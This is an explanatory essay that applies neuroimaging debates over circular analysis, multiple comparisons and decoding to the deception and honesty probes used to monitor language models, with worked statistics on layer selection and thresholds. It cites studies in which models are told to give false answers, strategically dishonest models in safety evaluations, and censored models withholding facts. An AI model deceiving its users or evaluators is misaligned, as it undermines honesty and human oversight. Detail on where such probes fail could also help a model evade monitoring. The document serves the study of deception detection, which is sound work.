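# What the neuroimaging debates over circular analysis, reverse inference and decoding imply for probing AI honesty

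## How states are decoded from brains and from language models

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activity of an artificial neural network to predict some property of what the network is processing. AI safety researchers build honesty probes, which take the numbers a language model computes while it produces an answer and return a score for how likely the answer is to be deceptive. A reliable probe would be very useful because a model's text can be false, and a reader who has only the text may have no way to find out.

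Neuroscientists have used the same kind of tool for longer, training classifiers on brain scans since the early 2000s to work out what a person is looking at or holding in memory, and sometimes whether the person is lying. In the long arguments about method that followed, critics said that researchers chose what to analyse using the same data they later used to test it, inferred mental states from signals with many possible causes, and assumed that the brain uses any information a classifier can extract from it. The two kinds of study work almost identically in outline, but whether the same criticisms apply to honesty probes depends on the details.

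### Two small experiments

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, usually a little over two millimetres on each side, and records one signal value per voxel every few seconds. Because the changes in blood oxygen lag behind the neural activity, *Knowing with Which Eye We See*, an fMRI study of signals from the left and right eye, shifted its data by 3.2 seconds.

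Conventional analyses test for regions that become more active as a whole during a task. They leave out the pattern of activity across the voxels within a region, which can differ between two conditions even when the average is the same (Mur, Bandettini and Kriegeskorte, 2009, *Revealing representational content with pattern-information fMRI*). Multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), or decoding, tests for such differences.

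Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe a minimal, hypothetical case. Over many trials, a person in the scanner views two striped patches, or gratings, with different orientations. The researchers restrict the analysis to a region of interest, here an anatomically defined part of the primary visual cortex. If the region has N voxels, each trial yields N numbers, which define a point in N-dimensional space. The researchers then use a linear classifier to look for a flat boundary in that space that separates the trials for one orientation from those for the other.

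A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked models from Google's Gemma 3 family 1,000 factual questions twice each, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to give a deliberately false answer. When asked for the green pigment that plants use to trap sunlight, the largest of these models answered "chlorophyll" under the honest instruction and "phyllocyanin" under the deceptive one. Inputs matched in this way, so that they differ in the property the probe is meant to detect, are called contrast pairs and serve the same purpose as the two gratings in the scanner.

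*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) uses 306 more tightly controlled contrast pairs, in which even the answer stays fixed. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France" follows a request to pretend to be an honest person in one version and a dishonest person in the other. The answer's wording is identical, so any difference in activations over it must come from the earlier instruction. The obvious alternative explanation for any signal the probe detects is therefore that it reflects the instruction itself rather than dishonesty.

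The counterpart of the region of interest is a choice of layer and token position. Kumar took the last token of each response, by which point the model has produced its whole answer. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 26 layers, and each activation in it consists of 1,152 numbers, so every response supplies 26 candidate points in a space of 1,152 dimensions. Kumar trained a probe at every layer, set aside the first 30 per cent of layers for fear that probes there might register little more than the instruction, and reported the best of the remainder, which was layer 8. (Picking the best of many layers is a selection, and it can inflate the result if the same data also supply the final score.)

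Both experiments can overfit. A classifier with hundreds of adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in its training data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) note in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that it can reach high accuracy on that data even when the activity contains no information about the stimulus. Researchers therefore test the classifier on data not used to train it.

Scanner time is expensive and trials are few, so fMRI studies usually reuse the data by cross-validation. *A parietal region processing numerosity of observed actions* is typical in scale. Its participants watched videos of one action or of three actions, with 72 trials of each spread over nine runs (a run is one continuous stretch of scanning). The researchers trained a linear classifier on eight runs, tested it on the ninth, repeated this until every run had served once as the test, and averaged the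 nine accuracies. The average can hide a fair amount of variation between rounds. In a teaching example from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH, 2017), five rounds give 77, 83, 71, 79 and 80 per cent correct, which average 78.

Text is easier to collect than brain scans, so Kumar could use a single split of the examples: 60 per cent for training, 20 for validation and 20 for the final test. Studies of probes also tend to report a different score, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example, here a response under the deceptive instruction, higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kumar's probe reached 0.999 on the test data for the smallest Gemma 3 model.

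### The linear decoder

The classifier at the centre of both experiments computes a single number from the activity and compares it with a threshold:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If the score is above zero, the decoder assigns the example to one condition, and otherwise to the other.

| | Brain scan | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| x | the signal in each voxel of the region on one trial | the activation at one layer and token position for one response |
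| n | the number of voxels in the region | the length of the activation (1,152 in the smallest Gemma 3) |
| w | one weight for each voxel | one weight for each entry of the activation; together, a direction in activation space |
| b | the offset that places the boundary between the two gratings | the offset that places the boundary between "honest" and "deceptive" |

The AUROC depends only on w, because changing b shifts every score by the same amount and preserves their order. A probe can therefore keep an excellent AUROC on new material while its threshold is badly misplaced, and anyone using it as an alarm has to check the threshold separately.

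Linear methods share the formula but differ in how they find w. Logistic regression, which Kumar used, converts the score into a probability and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels of the training examples as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. A difference of means needs no such fitting. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how models represent true and false statements, such as claims that a city is in a certain country. They averaged the activations for the true statements (μ⁺) and for the false ones (μ⁻) and set w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with b at zero in the simplest version. The eye-signal study used a similar method on voxels. It averaged the training patterns for each condition into a template and assigned each test pattern to the template with which it had the higher correlation.

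A voxel can have a large weight in w without containing any information about the condition, so w is not a reliable map of where the information sits. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, a review of the method, fairly describes a weight as the relative contribution of its voxel to successful classification, but a voxel can contribute just by cancelling noise in another voxel. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give an example with two voxels, simplified here. Voxel 1 measures signal plus noise, x₁ = s + e, and voxel 2 measures only the same noise, x₂ = e. The weights (1, −1) decode the signal perfectly, because x₁ − x₂ = s, and voxel 2 gets as large a weight as voxel 1 despite containing no signal.

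Marks and Tegmark describe essentially the same effect inside language models. Suppose truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that partly overlaps with it. Logistic regression will tilt w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. This improves classification but makes w a worse guide to the direction the model itself uses, so they argue for the plain difference of means. There may also be more than one direction to find. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a study of truthful and false answers, a second probe constrained to lie at right angles to the best one still classified better than chance.

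### Four claims that a successful decoder may support

Suppose that the decoder works on held-out data. Researchers and their readers may then draw any of four conclusions, each stronger than the last:

1. A classifier can tell the two conditions apart from the recorded activity.
2. The activity carries information about the property after which the researchers named the conditions, such as orientation, truth or deception.
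3. The brain or the model uses that information.
4. The person or the model is honest, is deceptive, or intends something.

Each step up this list needs evidence of its own, which a higher accuracy does not supply.

Performance reliably above chance on independent data is enough to show that a decoder can tell the conditions apart, but it does not show which feature separates them. In an example from Kriegeskorte and Douglas, a decoder is trained to distinguish the brain's response to one photograph of a cat from its response to one photograph of a dog, then tested on fresh measurements of the same two photographs. It should succeed nearly anywhere in the visual system, including the retina, because the two images differ in countless ways. Even a perfect score would not identify the feature. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) takes an AUROC of 1.000 to mean that the model's internal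 state "already encodes the distinction without any ambiguity". That is right if "the distinction" means whatever separates these two sets of inputs, but it does not follow that the separating feature is the one in the researcher's label.

To show that the activity reflects the named property, researchers have to vary everything else. In the cat and dog case, they would train on some animals and test on others, then try artificial images with only the ears or only the eyes to learn which features matter. Marks and Tegmark faced a subtler problem because, in their statements about cities, truth correlated with the probability the model assigned to the text (0.85), so a probe trained on those statements might have detected only probability. When they inserted the word "not", the correlation changed to −0.63, because a model given "The city of Paris is not in" still assigns a high probability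 to "France". A probe that works on both sets cannot be relying on probability alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether the wording of the statements could explain the probes' results. A classifier given only the words, with no access to the model, stayed close to chance on most of these truth datasets, and the published probes transferred between datasets substantially better in the comparisons at issue.

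This is decent evidence that the activations carry something about truth beyond surface form, but not that the probe's score measures truth wherever one applies it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a difference-of-means probe on statements about the locations of cities, and the probe separated true from false well. Given statements that were neither, it labelled them true or false with high confidence, despite an added procedure meant to let it abstain.

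Whether the system uses the information is a question about causes. Kriegeskorte and Douglas reserve the word "represents" for activity that serves to convey information to later stages, which use it to produce behaviour. A decoder trained by an outside observer is not one of those later stages. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* makes the related point that the amount of information potentially available in a signal depends on the decoding method, so that an analyst's method and the brain's own may extract different things. (Ritchie and colleagues call the habit of passing over this gap the decoder's dictum.)

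Evidence that a system uses decoded information comes from interventions, which are far easier to perform on language models than on brains. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then replaced single activations with those from a run in which the city was Toronto, which makes the statement true. Replacing activations at a few positions, including the punctuation at the end of the statement, moved the model's answer towards "TRUE". This showed that those activations affect the output, which decoding alone could not have shown.

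Even so, a model can use information about truth without being honest or dishonest. It may be labelling statements correctly because a user asked it to. Conclusions about deception also require a link between the signal and what the system is trying to bring about, and Kumar's data show how easily that link can be missing. Depending on the model, 29 to 41 per cent of the answers given under the deceptive instruction still contained the correct answer. For two of the models, Kumar tested the probe separately on these answers and on those where the model had lied as instructed. In one model, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 where the model had lied and 0.999 where it had included the correct answer. In the other, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998. The probe therefore responds to whether the model is working under a deceptive instruction, regardless of whether its answer is false.

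Kumar allows that this condition might amount to an intent to deceive, but thinks the identical scores favour the more mundane interpretation that the probe classifies instructions. The split between successful and failed lies is rough, because Kumar counted a lie as successful whenever the expected string was absent. At least one answer of "World War II" was counted as a lie because the key had "WWII". But a few mislabelled answers are unlikely to have produced two near-perfect scores, and the mundane interpretation seems more plausible until someone tests such a probe on a model that deceives without being instructed to.

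### How the comparison between the fields arose

According to *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?*, neuroscientists first developed pattern decoding on visual responses to faces, objects and the orientation of gratings, and only later applied it to memory and emotion. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace probing to neuroscience papers from 2003 to 2008 and date its use in machine learning from 2016, when several groups began to train classifiers on the layers of artificial networks. By 2021 machine-learning researchers were disputing what a successful probe shows. Ivanova and colleagues observed that neuroscientists had already had many of the same disputes, and their paper is an early explicit statement of what machine-learning researchers could learn from neuroscience.

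One paper defines a probe as a supervised model that finds the best mapping between a system's activations and a set of independently defined features, within limits on the form of the mapping. The mapping can run in either direction. A decoder predicts the feature from the activations and ignores all other variation in them. An encoder predicts the activations from the feature, which shows how much of the activity the feature accounts for. Nearly all probes of artificial networks before that paper were decoders. This matters for probing honesty because a decoder could classify deceptive answers perfectly from a feature that accounts for only a small part of the model's activity.

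The other choice is expressivity, the range of mappings the probe may use. If each stage of processing receives input only from the stage before, an unlimited decoder can extract from an early stage anything it can extract from a later one, because processing cannot add information about the input. A powerful enough classifier could therefore identify objects from retinal activity. Inferring that the retina recognises objects would be a mistake, which neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A very expressive probe can even memorise random labels. Restricting the probe to linear mappings prevents some of these errors, and many neuroscientists defend the restriction because a later stage could plausibly perform a linear readout. Ivanova and colleagues accept linearity as a reasonable approximation in many cases, but only as an approximation, since most of the steps between layers of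 a language model are nonlinear.

They argue mainly that neither choice has a right answer until the researcher has named a goal, and they list five. To test whether a feature can be predicted from the activity at all, a researcher can use any decoder, however complex. Comparing rival sets of features requires an encoder. A search for candidates for causal intervention can start with either an encoder or a decoder, provided that the intervention follows. Testing whether later stages could easily use a feature requires a decoder limited to operations those stages can perform. In a search for structure in the representation, the form of the mapping is itself the hypothesis, so a simple form is the interesting result.

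A developer who wants to flag deceptive answers only needs prediction, and may use whatever classifier works. Saying that the model uses a representation of deception is a causal claim, and Ivanova and colleagues state explicitly that probing cannot establish such a claim alone because it is a correlational method.

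## Double dipping: selecting and testing on the same data

Even the weakest claim about a decoder, that it can tell two conditions apart, requires test data that played no part in building it. Researchers who train classifiers rarely forget this when they fit the weights, but in the 2000s many neuroscientists overlooked it at an earlier step, when they used the test data to choose which voxels to analyse.

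Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, define double dipping as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it, when the result depends on the selection criterion under the null hypothesis (the assumption that the effect is absent). If an experiment with no real effect were repeated many times and the selected voxels still tended to show the effect, the selection would have biased the test. This happens when a researcher chooses the voxels that responded more to A than to B, then uses the same scan to test whether they respond more to A than to B. Choosing a region by anatomy avoids the problem, because the location of the amygdala, for example, does not depend on the noise in a particular scan.

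The bias comes from noise. Every measurement combines a real effect, if there is one, with random error, and selection favours voxels whose error happens to be in the expected direction. That error is still there when the researcher measures the effect in the same data. In a new scan, the error would be different and only the real effects would remain.

### Two demonstrations

Kriegeskorte and colleagues used scans of people looking at pictures of objects to show how large the distortion can be. In one task the participants judged whether each object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. Within the inferior temporal cortex, which responds to objects, the researchers selected every voxel whose response differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001 across all the runs. They divided the data only after this selection, training a classifier on the odd runs and testing it on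 the even ones. The classifier decoded both the category of the object and the task with more than 90 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50 per cent. Similar methods were widespread at the time.

They then put random numbers through the same steps and got equivalent results. When they repeated the analysis with a selection that did not use the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, task decoding also fell to chance, while category decoding fell to about 75 per cent and remained significant. The original analysis had therefore exaggerated one effect and appeared to show another for which there was no evidence, and the two had looked equally convincing.

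If voxels are selected using all the runs, noise can raise test accuracy even when the classifier is trained on the odd runs and tested on the even ones. A voxel is most likely to pass the selection if its noise favours the same condition in both halves, so what the classifier learns from noise in the odd runs also works on the even runs.

A milder distortion arises even when the region is active and the selection is statistically rigorous. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a volume of 18,000 voxels, 100 of which were equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region with the contrast A − D, correcting for the number of voxels tested, then averaged the signal within it and tested A − B, whose true value was zero. At a threshold that should give 5 false positives in 100 simulations they got 20, and at a threshold that should give 1 they got 9. The selected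 region was in the right place, but voxels at its edge were more likely to be included if noise had raised their reading for A.

The two results differ in size largely because one selection method had more freedom than the other. A method that can pick scattered voxels can fit the noise more closely than one that must pick a single solid cluster.

The same team examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 to find out how common the practice was. They found at least one non-independent selective analysis in 57 of them (42 per cent), and another 20 gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim might not rest on the distorted result, or the distortion might be small. Finding out would require checking each paper individually.

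### When selection and test are independent

Selecting voxels with one contrast and testing them with another does not make the two estimates independent, even if the contrasts are orthogonal. Researchers often defend a selection by pointing out that it used a different contrast from the test. For example, they might select voxels that respond strongly to A and B together (A + B) and then test the difference (A − B). These contrasts have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal because the products of corresponding weights sum to zero.

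Let a and b be the estimated responses to A and B in a voxel that contains only noise of variance σ², from n_A trials of A and n_B trials of B. Then

Cov(a + b, a − b) = Var(a) − Var(b) = σ²(1/n_A − 1/n_B)

which is zero only if there are equally many trials of each. With 150 trials of A and 50 of B it is negative. The estimate b is the less stable of the two, so voxels with a large sum tend to be those in which noise has raised b, and A − B comes out too low. For an ordinary least-squares analysis the general condition is

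c_selᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹c_test = 0

where the two c's are the lists of weights and X is the design matrix, which records the conditions at each time point. Noise that carries over from one time point to the next can introduce a further small bias.

The same arithmetic applies to a study of honesty with 900 honest answers and 100 deceptive ones. Keeping the neurons with the largest sum of the two group averages would bias a later comparison of the groups, but keeping those with the largest average over all 1,000 answers would not, at least if the noise is equally large in both groups. This is because the overall average weights each group's average in proportion to its number of answers.

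Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore propose a policy that puts the burden of proof on the researcher. The best option is to avoid selection by analysing every location and correcting for the number of tests. If selection is necessary, researchers may use all the data for both selection and testing only after showing that the result is independent of the selection criterion. Otherwise they should select and train on one part of the data and test on the other.

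Cross-validation is an acceptable way to divide the data as long as the researcher repeats the selection in every fold, using only that fold's training data. Selecting voxels amounts to giving each one a weight of 0 or 1, so it is part of training the classifier. The chosen voxels will differ from fold to fold, which is inconvenient but unavoidable.

### Implausibly high correlations

Double dipping became notorious through a different kind of study, which correlated people's brain activity with their scores on measures of personality or emotion. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) suspected that the published correlations were too high. One team had reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, and another a correlation of 0.96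 between proneness to anxiety and activity in a part of the visual system.

Their suspicion rested on a standard result from the theory of psychological testing. The reliability of a measure is roughly the correlation between two uses of it on the same people. Noise in either measure weakens any correlation between them:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Vul and colleagues estimated that personality scales seldom have a reliability above 0.8, and voxel-level fMRI measures seldom above 0.7. At those reliabilities, even a perfect true correlation of 1 should give an observed correlation of about √(0.8 × 0.7) = √0.56, or just under 0.75 (they give 0.74). With a more realistic true correlation of 0.5, the expected observed correlation would be 0.37.

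Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles and asked the authors how they had calculated their correlations. Of the 53 teams that answered, 28 had computed a correlation for each voxel, selected the voxels where it was high, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. To show the effect of this, Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, keeping voxels with a positive correlation at p < 0.01. With so few people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass that threshold, and among 10,000 voxels dozens will pass by luck. The reported correlation is therefore bound to be high, and a scatterplot of the selected data looks convincing.

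In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, a reply to Vul et al., Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) argued that most of the studies had made only one inference, a test of the whole brain for voxels with a non-zero correlation, and had then reported the correlation as a description. They also disputed the estimated ceiling on correlations, and in their simulation noise alone rarely produced large correlations at typical sample sizes. They accepted that the reported values were too high, but put the bias at about 0.12, which they called modest. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, also thought Vul et al. had overstated their case, and objected that it cast suspicion on sound methods of inference.

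In their *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009), Vul and colleagues conceded that 0.74 was an expected value, which a single sample could exceed. But 66 of the 78 correlations above it came from non-independent analyses. They rejected the estimate of 0.12 for the inflation, which came from comparing the average biased and unbiased correlations, because the inflation varies unpredictably from study to study. The only reanalysis they knew of had reduced one correlation from about 0.81 to about 0.56, which lowered the share of variance explained (the square of the correlation) from 66 to 31 per cent.

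They also did not accept that researchers had treated the correlations as mere description. One team had written that a region's activity accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in how accurately people sense their own bodies, while a questionnaire accounted for 16 per cent. That paper, at least, seems to have treated its correlation as more than description, since the comparison is meaningless unless the 74 per cent is a fair estimate.

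In *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, the statisticians Lindquist and Gelman (2009) found merit on both sides. They argued that a properly corrected test can establish that a correlation exists even though its reported value is "radically inflated". As an alternative to splitting the data, they suggested estimating all the voxels in one multilevel model, which pulls each estimate towards the overall average, especially the noisiest ones.

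About a year into the dispute, five of the participants, including Vul, Nichols and Lindquist, set out their shared views in Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size and that inference from a non-independent selective analysis is never acceptable. They judged slight distortions to be common and severe errors less common. They remained divided over whether a circular estimate should ever be published, even with a warning.

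The agreement is compatible with the defence offered by Lieberman and colleagues, that a study testing only whether an effect exists somewhere in the brain can still be valid if it overestimates the effect's size. This defence is of little use for honesty probes. The size of the effect is their main result, because users want to know how often the probe is right, and a probe that beats chance by an unknown margin is no use as an alarm.

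### Perfect separation of random labels

The crudest form of double dipping is to score a classifier on its own training data. For probes this is worthless, for a reason that takes only a little algebra. A linear probe on activations of length d has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights in w and the offset b. Give each of n training examples a label y of +1 for deceptive or −1 for honest. The probe classifies every example correctly if it satisfies

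w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, 2, …, n

which is a set of n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), a solution exists whatever the labels are. A researcher could toss a coin for every label and still find a flat boundary that separates the two groups perfectly.

In brain imaging, 100 trials and 100 voxels are enough for this to happen. Language model activations have far more dimensions. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, whose activations contain 1,152 numbers, any labelling of up to 1,153 responses is separable. In Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta that appears in several studies of deception, the limit is 8,193. With one activation per response, the 306 contrast pairs described earlier supply 612 points, which is below both limits. The problem continues past the limit, since the chance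 of separating random labels perfectly falls to one half only when n reaches 2(d + 1). A penalty on large weights limits the fit but still leaves training accuracy too high.

The result also bears on claims about how many directions in a model encode deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction from the activations before training the next. They counted about 20 directions in one small model and nearly 100 in larger ones. Each removal lowers the dimension by only one, so random labels would also stay separable through many rounds if there were few examples. Such a count is informative only to the extent that each direction classifies responses outside the training set.

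### The best of 80 layers

Held-out responses solve this problem, but choosing between probes by their held-out scores brings part of it back. Take a model with 80 layers, as Llama 3.3 70B has, and suppose that none of them contains any information about honesty. A researcher trains a probe at each layer and scores all 80 on the same 100 test responses, half of them deceptive. Every probe is guessing, so its number of correct answers has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The largest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer scores about

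50 + 2.43 × 5 ≈ 62 per cent

With 80 layers tested, at least one will reach 62 per cent by chance more often than not, even though the p-value computed for that layer alone would be about 0.01.

In a real model, each layer adds its output to a running total that it passes on, so neighbouring layers hold much the same information and their probes make many of the same mistakes. If the 80 layers behaved like 10 independent ones, the best probe would score about 58 per cent, and if they were all identical there would be no inflation. The size of the test set matters more. If all 80 layers were independent, the best probe would score about 54 per cent with 1,000 responses and about 76 per cent with 20.

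Selection can also make a good probe look almost perfect. If 80 independent probes each had a true accuracy of 95 per cent and were tested on 100 responses, the highest-scoring probe would get about 99 right.

These figures help to judge the result that Kumar reported for the smallest Gemma 3 model, an AUROC of 0.999 at the best of the 18 or so layers that remained after excluding the earliest. The test set held about 400 responses. Under pure noise, an AUROC on 400 responses varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the best of 18 independent layers would reach roughly 0.55. Selection cannot have produced 0.999, even if Kumar picked the layer by its test score. (The validation set is the proper place to pick it.)

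Claims about the winning layer are less secure. Layer 8 is the first layer past Kumar's cut-off, so a different cut-off could have changed which layer won. The reported interval of 0.998 to 1.0 comes from a bootstrap, which recomputes the score on random resamples of the test responses. Unless the bootstrap also repeats the choice of layer for each resample, the interval omits the uncertainty from that choice.

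Choosing one layer out of 80 is a mild selection compared with choosing voxels. A closer parallel to the 90 per cent accuracy from random numbers would be to search all of a model's neurons, using every answer, for those whose activity differs between honest and deceptive answers, and only then split the answers into training and test sets. That search has vastly more possible outcomes than the choice among 80 layers, because it can select any subset of several thousand neurons.

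### Where probe studies make their choices

The layer is the most visible choice, and a researcher can avoid bias by choosing it from someone else's data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model with 32 layers, because an earlier study by Ying and colleagues found that this layer had the highest AUROC across different kinds of deception. Neuroscientists do something similar when they locate a region with a separate scan. *Probe Generalization* trains its probes on role-playing scenarios and tests them on three other datasets. If Ying and colleagues used the same three datasets to rank the layers, the test data still influenced the choice.

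The paper's other settings limit this risk. It rescales the test activations with the training activations' mean and variance, and it keeps the first 100 principal components (the directions along which the training activations vary most) because they are easier to interpret rather than because they scored best.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes work by Long and colleagues on the same Llama model, in which the accuracy of probes on instructed deception peaked around layer 14. Because a peak is the best of many scores, any accuracy quoted there is likely to be somewhat too high. But two teams with different tasks arrived at neighbouring layers, whereas selection from noise would scatter the best-scoring layers across all 32. This is mild evidence that probes really do work better in the middle layers.

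The number of candidate probes multiplies when a study varies several settings at once. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) trains probes on Chinese models that withhold politically sensitive facts. For Qwen3 32B, it sweeps over layers and pairs of instructions (one honest, one deceptive) and selects layer 47 and the eighth pair. Eight pairs at each of the model's 64 layers would give 512 candidates, and the best of 512 independent random guessers on 100 responses scores about 65 per cent. The study has a development set of 10 questions, and making such choices on a development set is sound as long as none of its questions appears in the final test. But ten questions are very few for distinguishing hundreds of candidates, so the selected combination may have won by luck even if its final score is unbiased.

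Researchers have similar freedom in choosing token positions, since a probe can read the last token of a response, every token, or some stretch in between. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* trains on all the tokens of a stated fact except the last five, because the model's intention to continue truthfully or deceptively should show up there. At test time, it averages the scores over the whole response. Choosing positions for a reason like this cannot inflate the result, even if the reason is wrong, but trying several positions and keeping the best one can.

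Thresholds are easier to overlook because the AUROC does not depend on them. Many studies, including *Censored LLMs*, also report recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, which is the share of deceptive responses that the probe catches when its threshold is set to flag 1 honest response in 100. Suppose a researcher has 100 honest test responses and sets the threshold as low as possible while flagging only one of them, which puts it just above the second-highest honest score. A new honest response has a 2 in 101 chance of exceeding that score, so the true false-positive rate is on average about 2 per cent, double the reported figure. Researchers can detect the discrepancy by setting the threshold on one group of honest responses and measuring the false-positive rate on another.

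Finally, researchers choose which models and datasets to put in the headline. Boxo and colleagues report a maximum probe accuracy of more than 90 per cent across models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their abstract also says that accuracy was at chance in the smallest models, 70 to 80 per cent in those above 7 billion, and more than 90 per cent in versions trained to reason at length. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call headlining the best result selective reporting. It is a different fault from double dipping, since every number reported may be accurate. Accuracy also rises steadily with model size, so the maximum is unlikely to be just the highest of many noisy results. But a reader who remembers only the 90 per cent would expect too much of a probe on the next model. Choosing the best training set for each test set after seeing the results is worse, because it biases the scores themselves.

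### How far a fresh test set helps

A test set not used for training or selection gives an unbiased score for the chosen probe, however many layers, prompts and positions the researcher tried beforehand. Probe researchers can usually set one aside, because text is much cheaper to collect than brain scans. For results like Kumar's, with a strong signal and many examples, double dipping is therefore easy to avoid and unlikely to change the conclusion.

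Double dipping is a more serious threat where examples are scarce, as they are for the cases that matter most. Convincing instances of a model deceiving someone without being told to are hard to collect. A researcher who has 20 of them will be reluctant to set any aside for testing, and with 20 test responses the best of 80 useless layers scores 76 per cent. Lindquist and Gelman's multilevel approach could help by pulling the scores of individual layers towards their common average, but it does not replace new examples.

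The noise in the two sets also has to be independent. In fMRI, consecutive images share noise, so putting odd-numbered images in one set and even-numbered images in the other leaves the sets dependent. Neuroscientists instead assign whole scanning runs to one set or the other. Tokens from the same response are dependent in a similar way, so a study that trained on some and tested on others would get an inflated score. The two versions of a contrast pair share a question, as do paraphrases of it, so they should also go in the same set.

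Whether test data count as independent depends on the claim. Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues agree that separate runs from the same people are enough for a conclusion about those people, but that a conclusion about people in general requires new participants. By the same reasoning, testing a probe on new questions of the same kind supports a claim about one model answering such questions. A claim about deception in general also requires testing on new kinds of deception, and a claim about language models in general requires testing on other models.

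Reusing a test set also makes it less reliable. Once a researcher has adjusted a probe after seeing its score, the next score on the same data is no longer a clean test. This can happen across a whole field without anyone breaking the rule. Studies of deception probes share a small stock of datasets, many of them following earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and reuse one another's layers and settings. *Censored LLMs* begins by reproducing that team's probe at layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B with the same penalty on large weights, which is good practice for checking an implementation. But if later teams keep whichever settings did well on the shared datasets, those datasets gradually become training data.

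Testing on new data cannot correct a flaw that the training and test sets share. Kumar's probe probably detects the instruction to deceive rather than the deception itself. If so, it would also pass a test on entirely new questions with the same two instructions attached, because they would contain the same cue.

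## Choosing the baseline that counts as chance

A probe's score on fresh test data means little until it is compared with the score of a useless probe. Researchers usually compare it with guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. They need a more demanding baseline, because a probe can often beat guessing by a wide margin even on a network that has learned nothing.

### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, in ten-second blocks separated by twelve seconds of rest, and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested whether each voxel's signal differed between photographs and rest, as they would for a human participant. At a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster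 size of three voxels, 16 of the 8,064 voxels were significant, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

At a threshold of 0.001, about 8 of 8,064 noise voxels should pass by chance. If all the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or about 0.9997. Neighbouring voxels share noise, partly because the analysis smooths the images, so false positives tend to form clumps that look like real activity.

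Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with two standard corrections. One controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The other controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. No voxels remained significant under either correction, even when the researchers relaxed the limit from 0.05 to 0.25.

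The study shows only that researchers who run thousands of tests must correct for the number of tests. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of the 260 relevant fMRI studies in the 2008 volumes of *NeuroImage* reported no such correction. They also distinguished this error from double dipping, which exaggerates the effect in voxels that have already passed a test.

The dead salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credited it with changing how researchers think about correction. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) complain that people outside the field, and quite often inside it, cite the study as proof that fMRI is unreliable. They blame its only figure, which shows the uncorrected result, while the corrected result appears only in the text. The data do not support the broader conclusion, because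 both in the original salmon and in a second one that Taylor and colleagues scanned, clusters appeared before correction and none remained after it.

### Random networks in place of the fish

The dead salmon served as a null model, a system that lacks the effect in question and goes through the same analysis for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, released in December 2025 and since revised, applies this idea to artificial networks. For a language model, the null model is a copy with the same architecture but random weights.

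The error with the fish came from the number of tests, so correcting for that number removed it. Some cases in neural networks are harder, because a probe on random weights beats guessing by far more than luck could explain. Correcting for the number of tests won't help there, since guessing was the wrong baseline.

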